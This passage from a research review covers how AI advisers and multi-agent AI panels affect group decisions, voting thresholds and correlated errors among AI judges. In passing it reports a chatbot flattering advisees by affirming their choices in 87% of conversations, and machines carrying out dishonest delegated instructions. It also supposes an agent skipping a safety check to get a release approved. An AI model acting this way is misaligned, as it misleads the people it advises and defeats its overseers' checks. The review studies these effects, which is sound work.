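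Some participants were on a video call where they heard four people, secretly working for the experimenters, give these answers before they spoke themselves. Others heard a single "AI", actually a set of recordings in a synthetic voice, give its answer either alone or with a sentence or two of justification. On a scale where lower scores meant more conformity, the average was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that did not. The difference between the first two scores could easily be chance, so a single AI that gave reasons was about as influential as a unanimous group of people.

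The participants also wrote down an answer in private after each spoken one. With the human majority, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones. With the AI that gave reasons, only 2.6% did. People seem to have gone along with the human group in public while keeping their own opinion, which is the kind of hidden doubt Janis described in his theory of groupthink. A secret ballot should help against that. But Venerina and colleagues interpret their result as showing that the AI's reasons persuaded people, in which case a secret ballot would do little.

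The experiment does not show whether the AI made people more willing to accept harm. The paper describes the scripted answers as following moral rules rather than counting lives, yet one of the AI's quoted messages recommends an option because it "preserves more lives". The paper also describes the conformity score as a distance from answers derived from the control group, but does not make clear why a smaller distance would mean more conformity. This makes the comparison between people and AI harder to trust.

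Live conversations about real money showed no such effect. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The 572 participants included people whose job was to advise others. Those who discussed the decision with ChatGPT gave £25.80 on average, those who discussed it with a person gave £28.30, and those who got no advice gave £30.40. None of these differences was statistically significant, though a small effect of AI advice remains possible.

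This study tested generosity rather than risk-taking, but its conversations help explain why an AI adviser might not moderate people's choices. When the researchers asked the model to decide how much to donate itself, it gave away the whole £97 in all 20 attempts. When it advised people, it suggested an average of only £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. It had evidently adapted to the people it was advising. A separate analysis found that it affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Participants still rated it as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers.

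An adviser that fits its opinion to the person asking does not provide the independent view that the optimistic prediction requires. It might even help polarize a committee. If every member gets new arguments for what they already thought from a chatbot before the meeting, the persuasive-arguments theory predicts that the group will move further in the direction it was leaning. The donation experiment found no sign of people becoming more extreme, but its participants did not go on to discuss the decision with a group.

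### When several AI advisers agree

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how the number of AI advisers affects people's predictions, using 348 participants in Japan. Participants read 50 short profiles and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000, would commit another crime within two years, or would want to see a dating partner again. They gave a first answer, read the predictions of one, three or five AI advisers, and gave a final answer. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right in exactly 70% of cases, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations that came with its predictions.

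Three advisers were somewhat better than one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% for income, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% for dating. Accuracy did not differ significantly for reoffending. Panels of five were not significantly more accurate than a single adviser on any task.

If the advisers' errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. Participants didn't follow the majority in every case, so they couldn't benefit fully. The table shows how often people who first disagreed with the majority of a five-member panel switched to its answer.

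| Split among the five advisers | Chance the majority is right, if errors are independent | Changed answer: income | Changed answer: reoffending | Changed answer: dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 98.6% | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 92.7% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 70.0% | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A single dissenting adviser considerably reduced the pressure to conform on the reoffending and dating tasks, but the reduction on the income task was not statistically significant. When the panel split three to two, people became less confident, and their final answers were no more accurate than their first ones. This is not very surprising, because if advisers' errors are independent, a three-to-two majority is right only as often as a single adviser, and reading all five explanations gives people no more evidence than reading one.

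People were less likely to resist wrong advice when the advisers were unanimous. When all three advisers agreed on the wrong answer, people who had started with the right one kept it in 21% of cases for income, 42% for reoffending and 32% for dating. When only two of the three advisers were wrong, people kept the right answer in 60%, 75% and 65% of cases. Giving the advisers human faces, names and a chatty style made no significant difference to accuracy or to how much people relied on them.

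These results show how a panel could produce a false approval, but not whether a panel makes people bolder, because they measure accuracy and conformity. For the advisers, Tsuchiya and Baba deliberately chose models that made different predictions, but all of them had learned from the same 500 examples. A company that asked three copies of one language model about a release would get even less independent evidence, yet if the copies agreed, people might be as impressed as they were by these panels. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that an operator could create an "artificial majority" on purpose, since copying an AI is much easier than recruiting people.

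More advisers can also make it harder to learn from a bad result. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), people commanded a simulated naval battle with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence. They made a series of decisions before they saw the final score. After a defeat, they often blamed the wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the failure. The study had only 26 participants. Committees that approve releases face a similar difficulty, because the harm may appear months after the meeting.

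### One adviser for the whole group

A group might catch an AI's mistakes because one sceptical member could warn the others. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 people who worked alone with 92 groups, each formed with three members. All participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, and all saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used for this purpose. The groups discussed each case in a chat room until they agreed.

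The groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly in accuracy. This is understandable because COMPAS was right on only 56.7% of the cases the researchers had selected, so following it more often adds almost as many wrong answers as right ones.

In the chat records, members used the AI's prediction as a starting point for their own and went with it when they disagreed. This may be why discussion didn't help more, since both habits make the final decision less independent of the AI. Groups whose members had made different kinds of predictions before the experiment relied on the AI less, but they weren't more accurate.

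Of the findings about advice, this one is the most relevant to the danger of shared error, because it compares groups with individuals who saw the same AI. But it does not mean that groups with AI take more risk. If predicting "will not reoffend" counts as approving a release, copying COMPAS could cause false approvals or false rejections, depending on which mistakes the program makes. In the cases used here, it wrongly predicted reoffending for 44% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 11% of the white defendants who did not. A group that relies on an AI may therefore be too cautious about some cases and too lenient about others. Discussion seems to have offset some of the unfairness in this experiment, since accuracy differed less between Black and white defendants for groups than for individuals.

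Chiang and colleagues also found that groups were more confident than individuals when they rejected a wrong AI recommendation. A group that notices the AI's mistake may therefore find it easier to reject its advice, although groups follow the AI more often than individuals do.

### AI with a say of its own

People can ignore an adviser, but when an AI is a member of the group, its choices affect their outcomes. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 20 players chose between two identical roads for 40 rounds. Each road took 20 minutes when empty, 60 if the players split evenly and 100 if everyone chose it. Every round, a message named the road that had been less crowded in the previous round and warned that many drivers were expected to switch to it.

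Twenty copies of a small GPT model took about 96 minutes per journey on average, compared with about 62 minutes for groups made up only of people. The copies hardly varied, so nearly all of them made the same mistake of staying on the crowded road to avoid a rush that never came. The human groups stayed close to an even split, apparently because some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it.

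The researchers then mixed 240 other people with agents, in 24 groups. The agents almost never took the recommended road. People took it 65% of the time when they shared the group with 5 agents, 83% with 10 and 91% with 15. People in the all-human groups had taken it only about half the time, so an initial reaction to the warning opposite to the agents' does not fully explain these rates. People seem to have learned from experience that the road would be empty. With 15 agents, they took it 62% of the time in the first few rounds and 95% in the last ten. They did not know how many of the others were AI. In groups with 5 agents among the 20 players, people guessed on average that 63% were AI.

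If 15 agents all take one road and 5 people all take the other, the agents need 20 + 80 × 15/20 = 80 minutes and the people need 40. In the experiment, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. The whole group averaged 71 minutes, much better than the 96 minutes of an all-AI group, so the people moderated the agents' shared mistake.

They could do this only because each player chose a road alone. On a committee that makes one decision, 15 copies that shared a mistake would outvote 5 people who had noticed it. The experiment also measured coordination in a game where it helps to do the opposite of everyone else, not willingness to accept harm. The result depended on the model and its settings. When Ezaki and colleagues let the same GPT model reason before answering, or used Claude Haiku or Gemini instead, the agents still leaned away from the recommended road but did not lock onto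 the other one.

Voting also involves forming alliances, and people may be reluctant to ally with an AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports a study of 2,234 people who played a game in which three players divided 12 points and any two could agree on a split without the third. The researchers labelled some players as AI, although all were human. In groups with both labels, the players labelled AI earned about 18% less. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, their first offers averaged 2.4 points to the one labelled AI and 3.3 to the one labelled human. The gap remained when the researchers described the AI as acting for a person.

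A review board does not divide up points, so this is only a hint of how it might treat an AI member. If people gave an AI's vote less weight, they would get less protection when it was right to object, but they would also be less likely to follow it into a mistake. Giving it less weight is hard to reconcile with the behavior of the groups that let COMPAS settle their arguments. The difference may be that those groups were looking for the right answer, while the people dividing points were competing for money.

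Neither the bargaining game nor the road game shows how a committee's willingness to take risks changes when an actual AI has a vote that can change the result. Players in the bargaining game had real voting power, but none of them was an AI. The road game did include AI, but it involved no joint decision.

### Does AI give people cover?

There is little evidence that people feel free to blame AI advisers. After their experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba asked participants whether responsibility for the outcome lay with the AI. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average answer was below 2 in every condition, and larger panels made no significant difference. Chiang and colleagues found that groups gave the AI more credit than individuals did when both the AI and the final decision were right, but this doesn't show that groups also shift blame to it. None of the people in these studies had to explain a disaster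 to a court or a newspaper, though, which probably made it easier for them to accept responsibility.

Delegation is different, because people can leave the objectionable step to the AI. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people instruct a machine to do tasks in which cheating paid. An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that people asked for more cheating when they could set the machine a general goal or choose its training examples than when they had to tell it exactly what to do. This happened whether they had chosen to delegate or had to, so dishonest people choosing to use the machine can't be the whole explanation.

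The effect concerns honesty, and a person may cheat without wanting to take risks. But it is better evidence that AI gives people cover than the answers about responsibility are, because it shows what people did when they could keep their instructions vague. A manager who would never write "ignore the failed safety test" might tell an agent to get the release approved by Friday. The manager has not asked for anything dangerous, and may never learn that the agent skipped a check.

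A human delegate seems more likely than a machine to refuse. According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the study, machines were often more willing than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the specific task reduced this willingness but usually did not eliminate it.

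Whether advice comes from a person or a machine, by contrast, may matter little. Maier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from a person or from AI. Someone who follows such advice still has to do the cheating personally, unlike someone who delegates it.

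## How many approvals should a decision need?

Requiring more approvals lets through fewer bad proposals but also blocks more good ones. The right number depends on how common and how harmful bad proposals are, how reliable the approvers are, and how often they make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes matter especially for AI panels, because models from different companies often fail on the same cases.

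### From one approval to unanimity

To compare rules, Sah and Stiglitz describe each member by two numbers: the chance *pG* that the member approves a good proposal, and the chance *pB* that the member approves a bad one. If members judge independently, the chance that at least *k* of *n* approve is

*A*(*p*) = Σ *C*(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*,

where *C*(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick the *j* members who approve. Li and Hai measure how badly a rule does by

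loss = (1 − *A*(*pG*)) + *κA*(*pB*).

Here 1 − *A*(*pG*) is the share of good proposals that the committee rejects, and *A*(*pB*) is the share of bad ones that it approves. The weight *κ* (kappa) combines how common bad proposals are with how much they cost:

*κ* = (share of bad proposals × cost of a false approval) / (share of good proposals × cost of a false rejection).

Of the 100 releases in the earlier example, 90 are good, each worth 4.95 on average, and 10 are bad, each losing 20.3, so *κ* is (10 × 20.3)/(90 × 4.95), or about 0.46. The table shows what happens under each rule if five people vote on these releases and each approves 80% of the good ones and 25% of the bad ones.

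| Approvals needed | Good releases approved | Bad releases approved | Best rule when *κ* is | Net gain from the 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 76.3% | below 0.016 | 290.5 |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 36.7% | 0.016 to 0.19 | 368.0 |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 10.4% | 0.19 to 2.3 | 398.7 |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 1.6% | 2.3 to 28 | 325.3 |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.1% | above 28 | 145.8 |

A majority rule does best here. Requiring unanimity stops nearly every bad release, but it also rejects two-thirds of the good ones, so it earns less than the 242.5 that approving everything would bring in.

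The ranges of *κ* come from comparing each rule with the next stricter one. Requiring three approvals and requiring four give different results only when exactly three members approve. That happens to 20.5% of good proposals and 8.8% of bad ones, a ratio of 2.33, so requiring four is better only if *κ* is above 2.33. Similarly, unanimity is best only if *κ* is above 28. If one release in ten is bad, that means a false approval would have to be about 250 times as bad as a false rejection. If *κ* is above about 336, even five approvals are too little evidence, and rejecting everything is best.

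The ranges are wide, so a committee can often choose the right rule from a rough estimate of *κ*. If it knows only that *κ* lies between 0.5 and 2, it should still use a majority.

Sah and Stiglitz prove that requiring a majority is optimal when *κ* is 1 and members are as likely to approve a bad proposal as to reject a good one. A committee should require more than a majority if *κ* is above 1 and its members are more likely to approve bad proposals than to reject good ones. The number of required approvals should also rise as the committee grows, though by less than the number of new members. If the committee in the table grew to nine but still required only three approvals, it would approve 39.9% of bad releases, up from 10.4%.

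The number of reviews matters too. Every member of a committee reviews every proposal, whereas a chain of reviewers who must all approve can stop at the first rejection. In the example, a chain of five would approve the same releases as a committee that requires unanimity, but would need only 1.3 reviews on average for a bad release and 3.4 for a good one.

### Mistakes that members share

Adding members can reduce both kinds of error. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if members are right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority's error rate falls toward zero as the group grows. If each member is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 5.8% of the time with five members and 2.0% with nine.

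But members who share training, information or habits of thought also share mistakes. To model this, Li and Hai treat each member's judgement as a score with a common part and a private part:

score = √*ρ* × common part + √(1 − *ρ*) × private part.

Each part is a random draw from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and a member approves if their score falls below a cut-off. The number *ρ* is the correlation between any two members' scores. In a large committee the private parts average out, but the common part does not, because everyone has the same one. However many members vote, a majority's error rate can't fall below

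Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*),

where *p* is the chance that one member is right, Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal draw is below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. For *p* = 0.8, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 0.842. If *ρ* is 0.5, dividing by √0.5 gives 1.19, and Φ(−1.19) is about 11.7%. An unlimited number of such voters would therefore remove less than half of the 20% error rate of a single voter.

Correlation also affects small committees. The next table compares the five-member committee when votes are independent and when they are correlated, with *ρ* = 0.5 for both good and bad releases.

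| Approvals needed | Good approved, independent | Good approved, *ρ* = 0.5 | Bad approved, independent | Bad approved, *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 97.6% | 76.3% | 56.6% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 85.3% | 10.4% | 20.0% |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 72.9% | 1.6% | 10.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 51.2% | 0.1% | 3.8% |

With *ρ* = 0.5, unanimity lets through almost 40 times as many bad releases as it does with independent members. It also approves more of the good ones, because a lone objector is less likely when members judge alike. Unanimity therefore becomes the best rule once *κ* is above about 3.3, instead of 28. That doesn't make it safe, because a unanimous vote is now weaker evidence that a release is good. With independent members, unanimous approval is 336 times as likely for a good release as for a bad one. With *ρ* = 0.5 it is only about 14 times as likely, which is not much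 stronger evidence than two independent approvals (3.2 × 3.2, or about 10).

Unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that a proposal is good than approval with one dissent. Li and Hai show that this can happen when members' errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. In their nine-member example, eight approvals are better evidence than nine, because good proposals usually attract an objection or two from members who err independently, while a single deceptive fault in a bad proposal can fool everyone at once. *When Consensus Acquits* reaches a similar conclusion about courts whose judges may all have been bribed or pressured. In its model, the best rule is to acquit a defendant whom every judge votes to convict, but it may allow conviction if one judge dissents. The paper cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, as having such a rule.

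### How alike AI voters are

Li and Hai tested the theory on 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models reviewed computer programs, checked claims against evidence, looked for errors in maths solutions, and judged whether answers to tricky questions were true. Each model voted four times on every item, with some randomness in three of the votes.

Asking the same model three times and taking the majority vote reduced the loss by only 0.001 on average, because the median correlation between a model's repeated votes was 1.00. Models from different families did better, but their votes still had a correlation of about 0.6. At that correlation, a majority vote among voters who are each right 80% of the time will be wrong at least about 13.9% of the time. Models from the same family were not reliably more alike than models from different ones, so a company can't ensure independence just by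 buying from several suppliers.

When Li and Hai increased committees from 3 to 25 models, the majority's loss fell by 10% to 20% on three of the four tasks but rose slightly on the maths problems. Many of the smaller models were close to guessing on those, and Condorcet's result implies that adding voters who are usually wrong makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Choosing the number of approvals mattered more. Li and Hai used half of the items to estimate the models' error rates and correlations, chose a rule for each committee and each value of *κ*, and tested it on the other half. This reduced the loss by 15.7% compared with always using a majority. About 82% of that reduction came from adjusting the threshold to *κ* while treating votes as independent, and the rest came from taking the correlations into account.

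A company could therefore get most of the benefit by estimating how often its reviewers approve known good and known bad cases, without measuring how alike the reviewers are. But Li and Hai only tried values of *κ* between 0.25 and 4. When *κ* is much higher, a committee relies on unanimity or near-unanimity, and correlation weakens those rules most. The models also had to answer in a single word. Letting them reason first tended to reduce the correlations among open models, though the estimates are uncertain.

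Overlap can also be expressed as the effective number of voters, which Batra and colleagues calculated for three debating agents. For *n* members it is

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the average correlation between members' errors. The *r* here is a correlation between the errors themselves, not between the hidden scores behind them, so one can't put it into the formula for the lowest possible error. In the five-member example, a score correlation of 0.5 on good releases corresponds to an *r* of only about 0.29.

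Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges pick the better of two responses. They made ten judges by prompting five open models in two ways each. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten counted as about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 92% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, so they counted as 1.41 independent judges. More capable judges make fewer mistakes, but they may make the same ones.

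The effective number does not measure how accurate a panel is. On one set of 400 comparisons, a mixed panel of 11 strong and weak models had an effective number of 3.83, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the majority of the three strong models (93.3%). The number is more useful as a warning against overconfidence. When Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of responses and treated every judge's vote as separate evidence, they found a statistically significant difference in up to 28% of comparisons where a test that allowed for shared errors did not.

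Agreement among judges therefore can't replace a check against the truth. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found that 13 of 49 healthcare studies using AI judges had no human experts check the judges. They point out that the usual measures of agreement can't distinguish accurate judges from judges that all lack the same knowledge.

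### Letting a few objections decide

Some AI reviewers approve too much. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues had 14 models check AI-written advice on 366 faulty programs by school students. Most models recognised at least 96% of the valid advice but caught less than 25% of the invalid advice. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid advice.

A *minority veto* works better when reviewers are this agreeable. Jain and colleagues rejected advice if at least four of the 14 models objected, which means requiring 11 approvals when everyone votes. This rule raised the share of invalid advice caught to 30.9% and still approved 95.5% of the valid advice. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a low bar for objections can help because an objection from a reviewer who rarely objects is much stronger evidence than an approval.

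The researchers mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's advice was valid. After they repaired most of the missing or unreadable verdicts, their largest error was 2.8 percentage points with the veto and 4.8 points with a majority. On the original data, in which nearly a tenth of the verdicts were missing or unreadable, the largest error with a majority was 14.8 points. Missing verdicts hardly affected the veto, because it counts only actual objections. A rule that requires a fixed number of approvals treats a missing verdict as a vote against, so anyone who writes such a rule should decide how to count missing verdicts.

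The veto still let through more than two-thirds of the invalid advice. Jain and colleagues also needed advice that people had already checked to work out that four was the right number of objections. With such data, they did better by estimating how often each model wrongly approved or rejected advice and correcting for it, which reduced the largest error to 1.2 points.

### Where one more check can help

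A committee that can make one extra check should know which decisions the check could change. In a majority vote among seven members, one vote can change the outcome only when the count is 4 to 3. If approval must be unanimous, a member's vote can change the outcome only if everyone else approves.

In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), seven AI judges read 3,241 computer programs and voted on whether each was correct. Shu then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the program's tests. On the 4-to-3 votes, which were 16.2% of the total, replacing a random judge raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. It could not change the other decisions. Always replacing a judge from the winning side worked better, raising accuracy over all the programs from 82.4% to 85.6%. A committee that replaces votes this way can save money by running the tests only after a close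 vote.

However, one more vote would not have changed the result in 370 of the panel's 569 mistakes. Using the tests alone, without the judges, was right 87.6% of the time, more often than any of these combinations. A committee with access to a good test should therefore consider letting the test decide instead of giving it one vote in seven. The comparison somewhat favors the tests, because Shu defined a correct program as one that passed the full test set from which these tests were taken.

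The effective number of voters did not show this benefit. It barely changed when the test replaced a judge, because it averages over all the programs, and one vote could not affect most of them. Shu also reports an earlier finding by Kohli that nine leading AI judges from seven families counted as only about two voters, and that even combining their votes ideally would recover at most about 11% of the lost reliability.

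### When members think about the rule

So far we have assumed that every member votes according to their own judgement. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argue in *Convicting the Innocent* that rational members won't always do this if a decision needs unanimity. They model juries, where convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to approving a bad proposal.

Suppose the five members in the earlier example judge independently, and one of them thinks a release is bad. Her vote matters only if the other four approve. The combination of four approvals and her own doubt is 28 times as likely for a good release as for a bad one, so if *κ* is below 28, she should approve against her own judgement.

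But the other members can reason in the same way, which makes their approvals less informative. At *κ* = 1, nobody gains by changing their strategy when every member approves 54% of the releases they privately think are bad. The unanimous committee then approves 61.4% of good releases and 11.8% of bad ones. A majority rule gives members no reason to vote against their own judgement here, and it does better on both counts, approving 94.2% of good releases and 10.4% of bad ones.

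Adding members makes the problem worse. With nine members, a committee that requires unanimity approves 13.9% of bad releases, while one that requires a majority approves 4.9%. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* explains that the result undermines a natural way to follow the legal principle that convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty, because requiring more votes to convict may not make wrongful convictions rarer.

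This objection seems limited, because the doubtful member should vote honestly if *κ* is above 28, and those are exactly the cases in which unanimity was already the best rule. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument is therefore strongest against committees that demand unanimity as a general precaution when the stakes don't justify it.

Members can also talk before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) defends unanimity by adding communication and the possibility of a mistrial to the model. If five members want the same thing and honestly report their opinions in a trial vote, they can see that three think the release is good, agree that three is enough, and all approve. The formal rule then makes no difference. This may not work if members weigh the harms differently, because some then have a reason to misreport their opinions. Discussion can also make members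 copy one another. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), Feddersen says that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six people, with and without discussion. Under unanimity, many people voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. The theory predicted the groups' final decisions less accurately. The experiment confirms that people take the voting rule into account, but it doesn't justify expecting unanimity to fail as badly as the theory predicts.

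None of the studies of AI panels described above tested this, because their models judged each case separately and the researchers combined the votes afterwards. One reason not to tell an AI reviewer the voting rule, or how many others are voting, is that it then can't adjust its vote to them.

### One approval across separate organisations

Sometimes several organisations could each take a risky step alone, without a committee's approval. If five laboratories each know how to make a dangerous virus and could publish the method, it stays secret only if all five decide against publishing. This has the same effect as a rule that requires only one approval, although nobody chose that rule.

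Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this leads to too many harmful actions even when everyone wants what is best for the world. In their model, each of *N* agents estimates the value of an action. The estimate is the true value *V* plus a random error, and an agent acts if the estimate is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is below *x*, the chance that at least one agent acts is

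1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ.

Suppose the action is harmful, with *V* = −1, and errors follow a standard normal distribution. A single agent would act 16% of the time, but the chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. The outcome depends on the group's most optimistic opinion, which becomes less accurate as the group grows, whereas Condorcet's result concerns the middle of the group's opinions, which becomes more accurate.

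The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the *winner's curse* in auctions. The winner of an auction may have paid too much, because every other bidder thought the item was worth less (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*). Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples include Thomas Austin, who brought a couple of dozen European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so earlier. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

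An agent can reduce the problem without talking to anyone by considering what it would mean if nobody else wanted to act. Its action is decisive only if everyone else has refused, so it should be more cautious. Similar reasoning makes a doubtful member more willing to approve under unanimity, because her vote is decisive only if everyone else has approved. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious agents should be when the values of possible actions and the errors in estimating them are equally spread out. A lone agent should act if its estimate is above 0, each of two agents if it is above 0.54, and each of four if it is above 1.

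The same problem can also block good actions. Any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, so the most pessimistic of the five can decide the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a form of the unilateralist's curse in which one member can block an action rather than take it.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support a general rule against acting alone, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues partly concede the point. This fits the screening model, in which *κ* is tiny and one approval should be enough if nearly all the actions people consider are good and the bad ones do little damage. The curse matters most where a mistake would do great harm, such as the release of a virus, and the good record of past inventions gives little reassurance in such cases.

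Correlation between votes reduces the curse. In the second table, one-approval committees let through 76.3% of bad releases when votes were independent and 56.6% when *ρ* was 0.5. Five companies that relied on the same AI model to judge a dangerous step would be less likely to include a lone optimist, but if the model was wrong, all five might go ahead.

### A mixture that everyone accepts

A group that needs everyone's consent can sometimes agree on a random mixture of options when no single option satisfies everyone, so it doesn't always have to choose between one risky proposal and nothing. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies such cases. For example, a company might send 90% of requests to a powerful but riskier model and 10% to a safer one.

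In one example, three parties score three options from 0 to 1, and each party has a minimum score it will accept.

| Party | Option A | Option B | Option C | Minimum | Score of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Party 2 rejects A, party 3 rejects B and party 1 rejects C. But if the company uses A 25% of the time, B 60% and C 15%, every party's average score is above its minimum.

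Choo and colleagues' method for finding such a mixture is to propose one and ask each party only whether it would accept. If a party refuses, the next step is to ask it more questions to learn which mixtures it would accept, then propose another. The method either finds a mixture that everyone accepts or proves that none exists. For example, if one party needs option A at least 60% of the time and another needs option B at least 60% of the time, no mixture can satisfy both. The group then has to find a new option, such as an added safeguard.

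The method assumes that each party judges a mixture by its average score. This is reasonable for small harms that occur in proportion to use, such as occasional wrong answers, but less so when a single failure would be a disaster. If a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each time it handles a request, cutting its use from 1,000 requests to 100 lowers the chance of at least one disaster only from almost 100% to about 63%. A safety team that cared about that chance would score the mixture far lower than its average.

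## Do speaking order, assigned dissent and the power to overrule change the decision?

A committee's procedure sets how many approvals a proposal needs, who speaks first, who has to disagree, who closes the discussion and whose objection can stop a proposal. The choices other than the number of approvals can also change decisions a great deal, but most experiments on them measured whether groups found the right answer or how members felt about the meeting. The clearest change in how readily a group went ahead occurred in a simulated surgery department when researchers rewrote the chair's instructions.

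### Facts that only one member has

In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus devised the *hidden profile* task, which a group can solve only by pooling what its members know. Every member receives a set of shared facts, which favour a wrong option, and some facts that nobody else has. Members don't know which of their facts are shared.

In an example from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026), four agents must choose whether to evacuate people to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or up to North Hill. All four know that both towns are ready to receive people, that the school on North Hill lacks privacy and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails there. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about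 to release water. Neither fact is very alarming alone, but together they mean that the bridge will probably flood. Between them, the other two agents know that a supply truck was heading to the tunnel and that a massive fire has blocked the truck, which rules out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by the driveway.

A software release can be dangerous in the same way. If one reviewer knows only that the software skips a permission check under heavy load, and another knows only that a customer is about to put it under heavy load, each would reasonably vote to release it.

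Human groups tend to discuss facts that everyone already has. On three tasks that split the facts among group members, Li and colleagues found that people were right 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, while people who had all the facts from the start were right 60.4% of the time. The gap was larger for AI agents. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of agents were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but models that reasoned well alone did not reliably do well in groups.

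The groups had little trouble using the facts once an agent mentioned them. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 3.7% of the time. When Li and colleagues made every agent's first message contain everything it knew, the figure rose to 92.6%. Simply telling agents to share everything worked much less well.

A short procedure improved accuracy nearly as much as forced disclosure did. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summed up the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80% in GPT-4.1 groups and from below 20% to above 70% in groups of two Gemini models. Because the procedure combines sharing facts with looking for objections, we can't tell how much each contributed.

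Discussion may help less as groups grow. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. The trend is uncertain because most group sizes were tested on only five to seven tasks.

### An AI that runs the discussion

If groups decide badly because members don't share what they know, a facilitator who draws out quiet members should help, even without knowing anything about the decision. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* with 138 three-person groups, each choosing the best of three job candidates. The facilitator, GPT-5, did not know the candidates' ratings, but it could summarise the chat, prompt a quiet member, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly.

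The share of groups that agreed on the best candidate was 32.6% without a facilitator and 56.5% with one, whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may therefore come from helping people agree rather than helping them find the best candidate.

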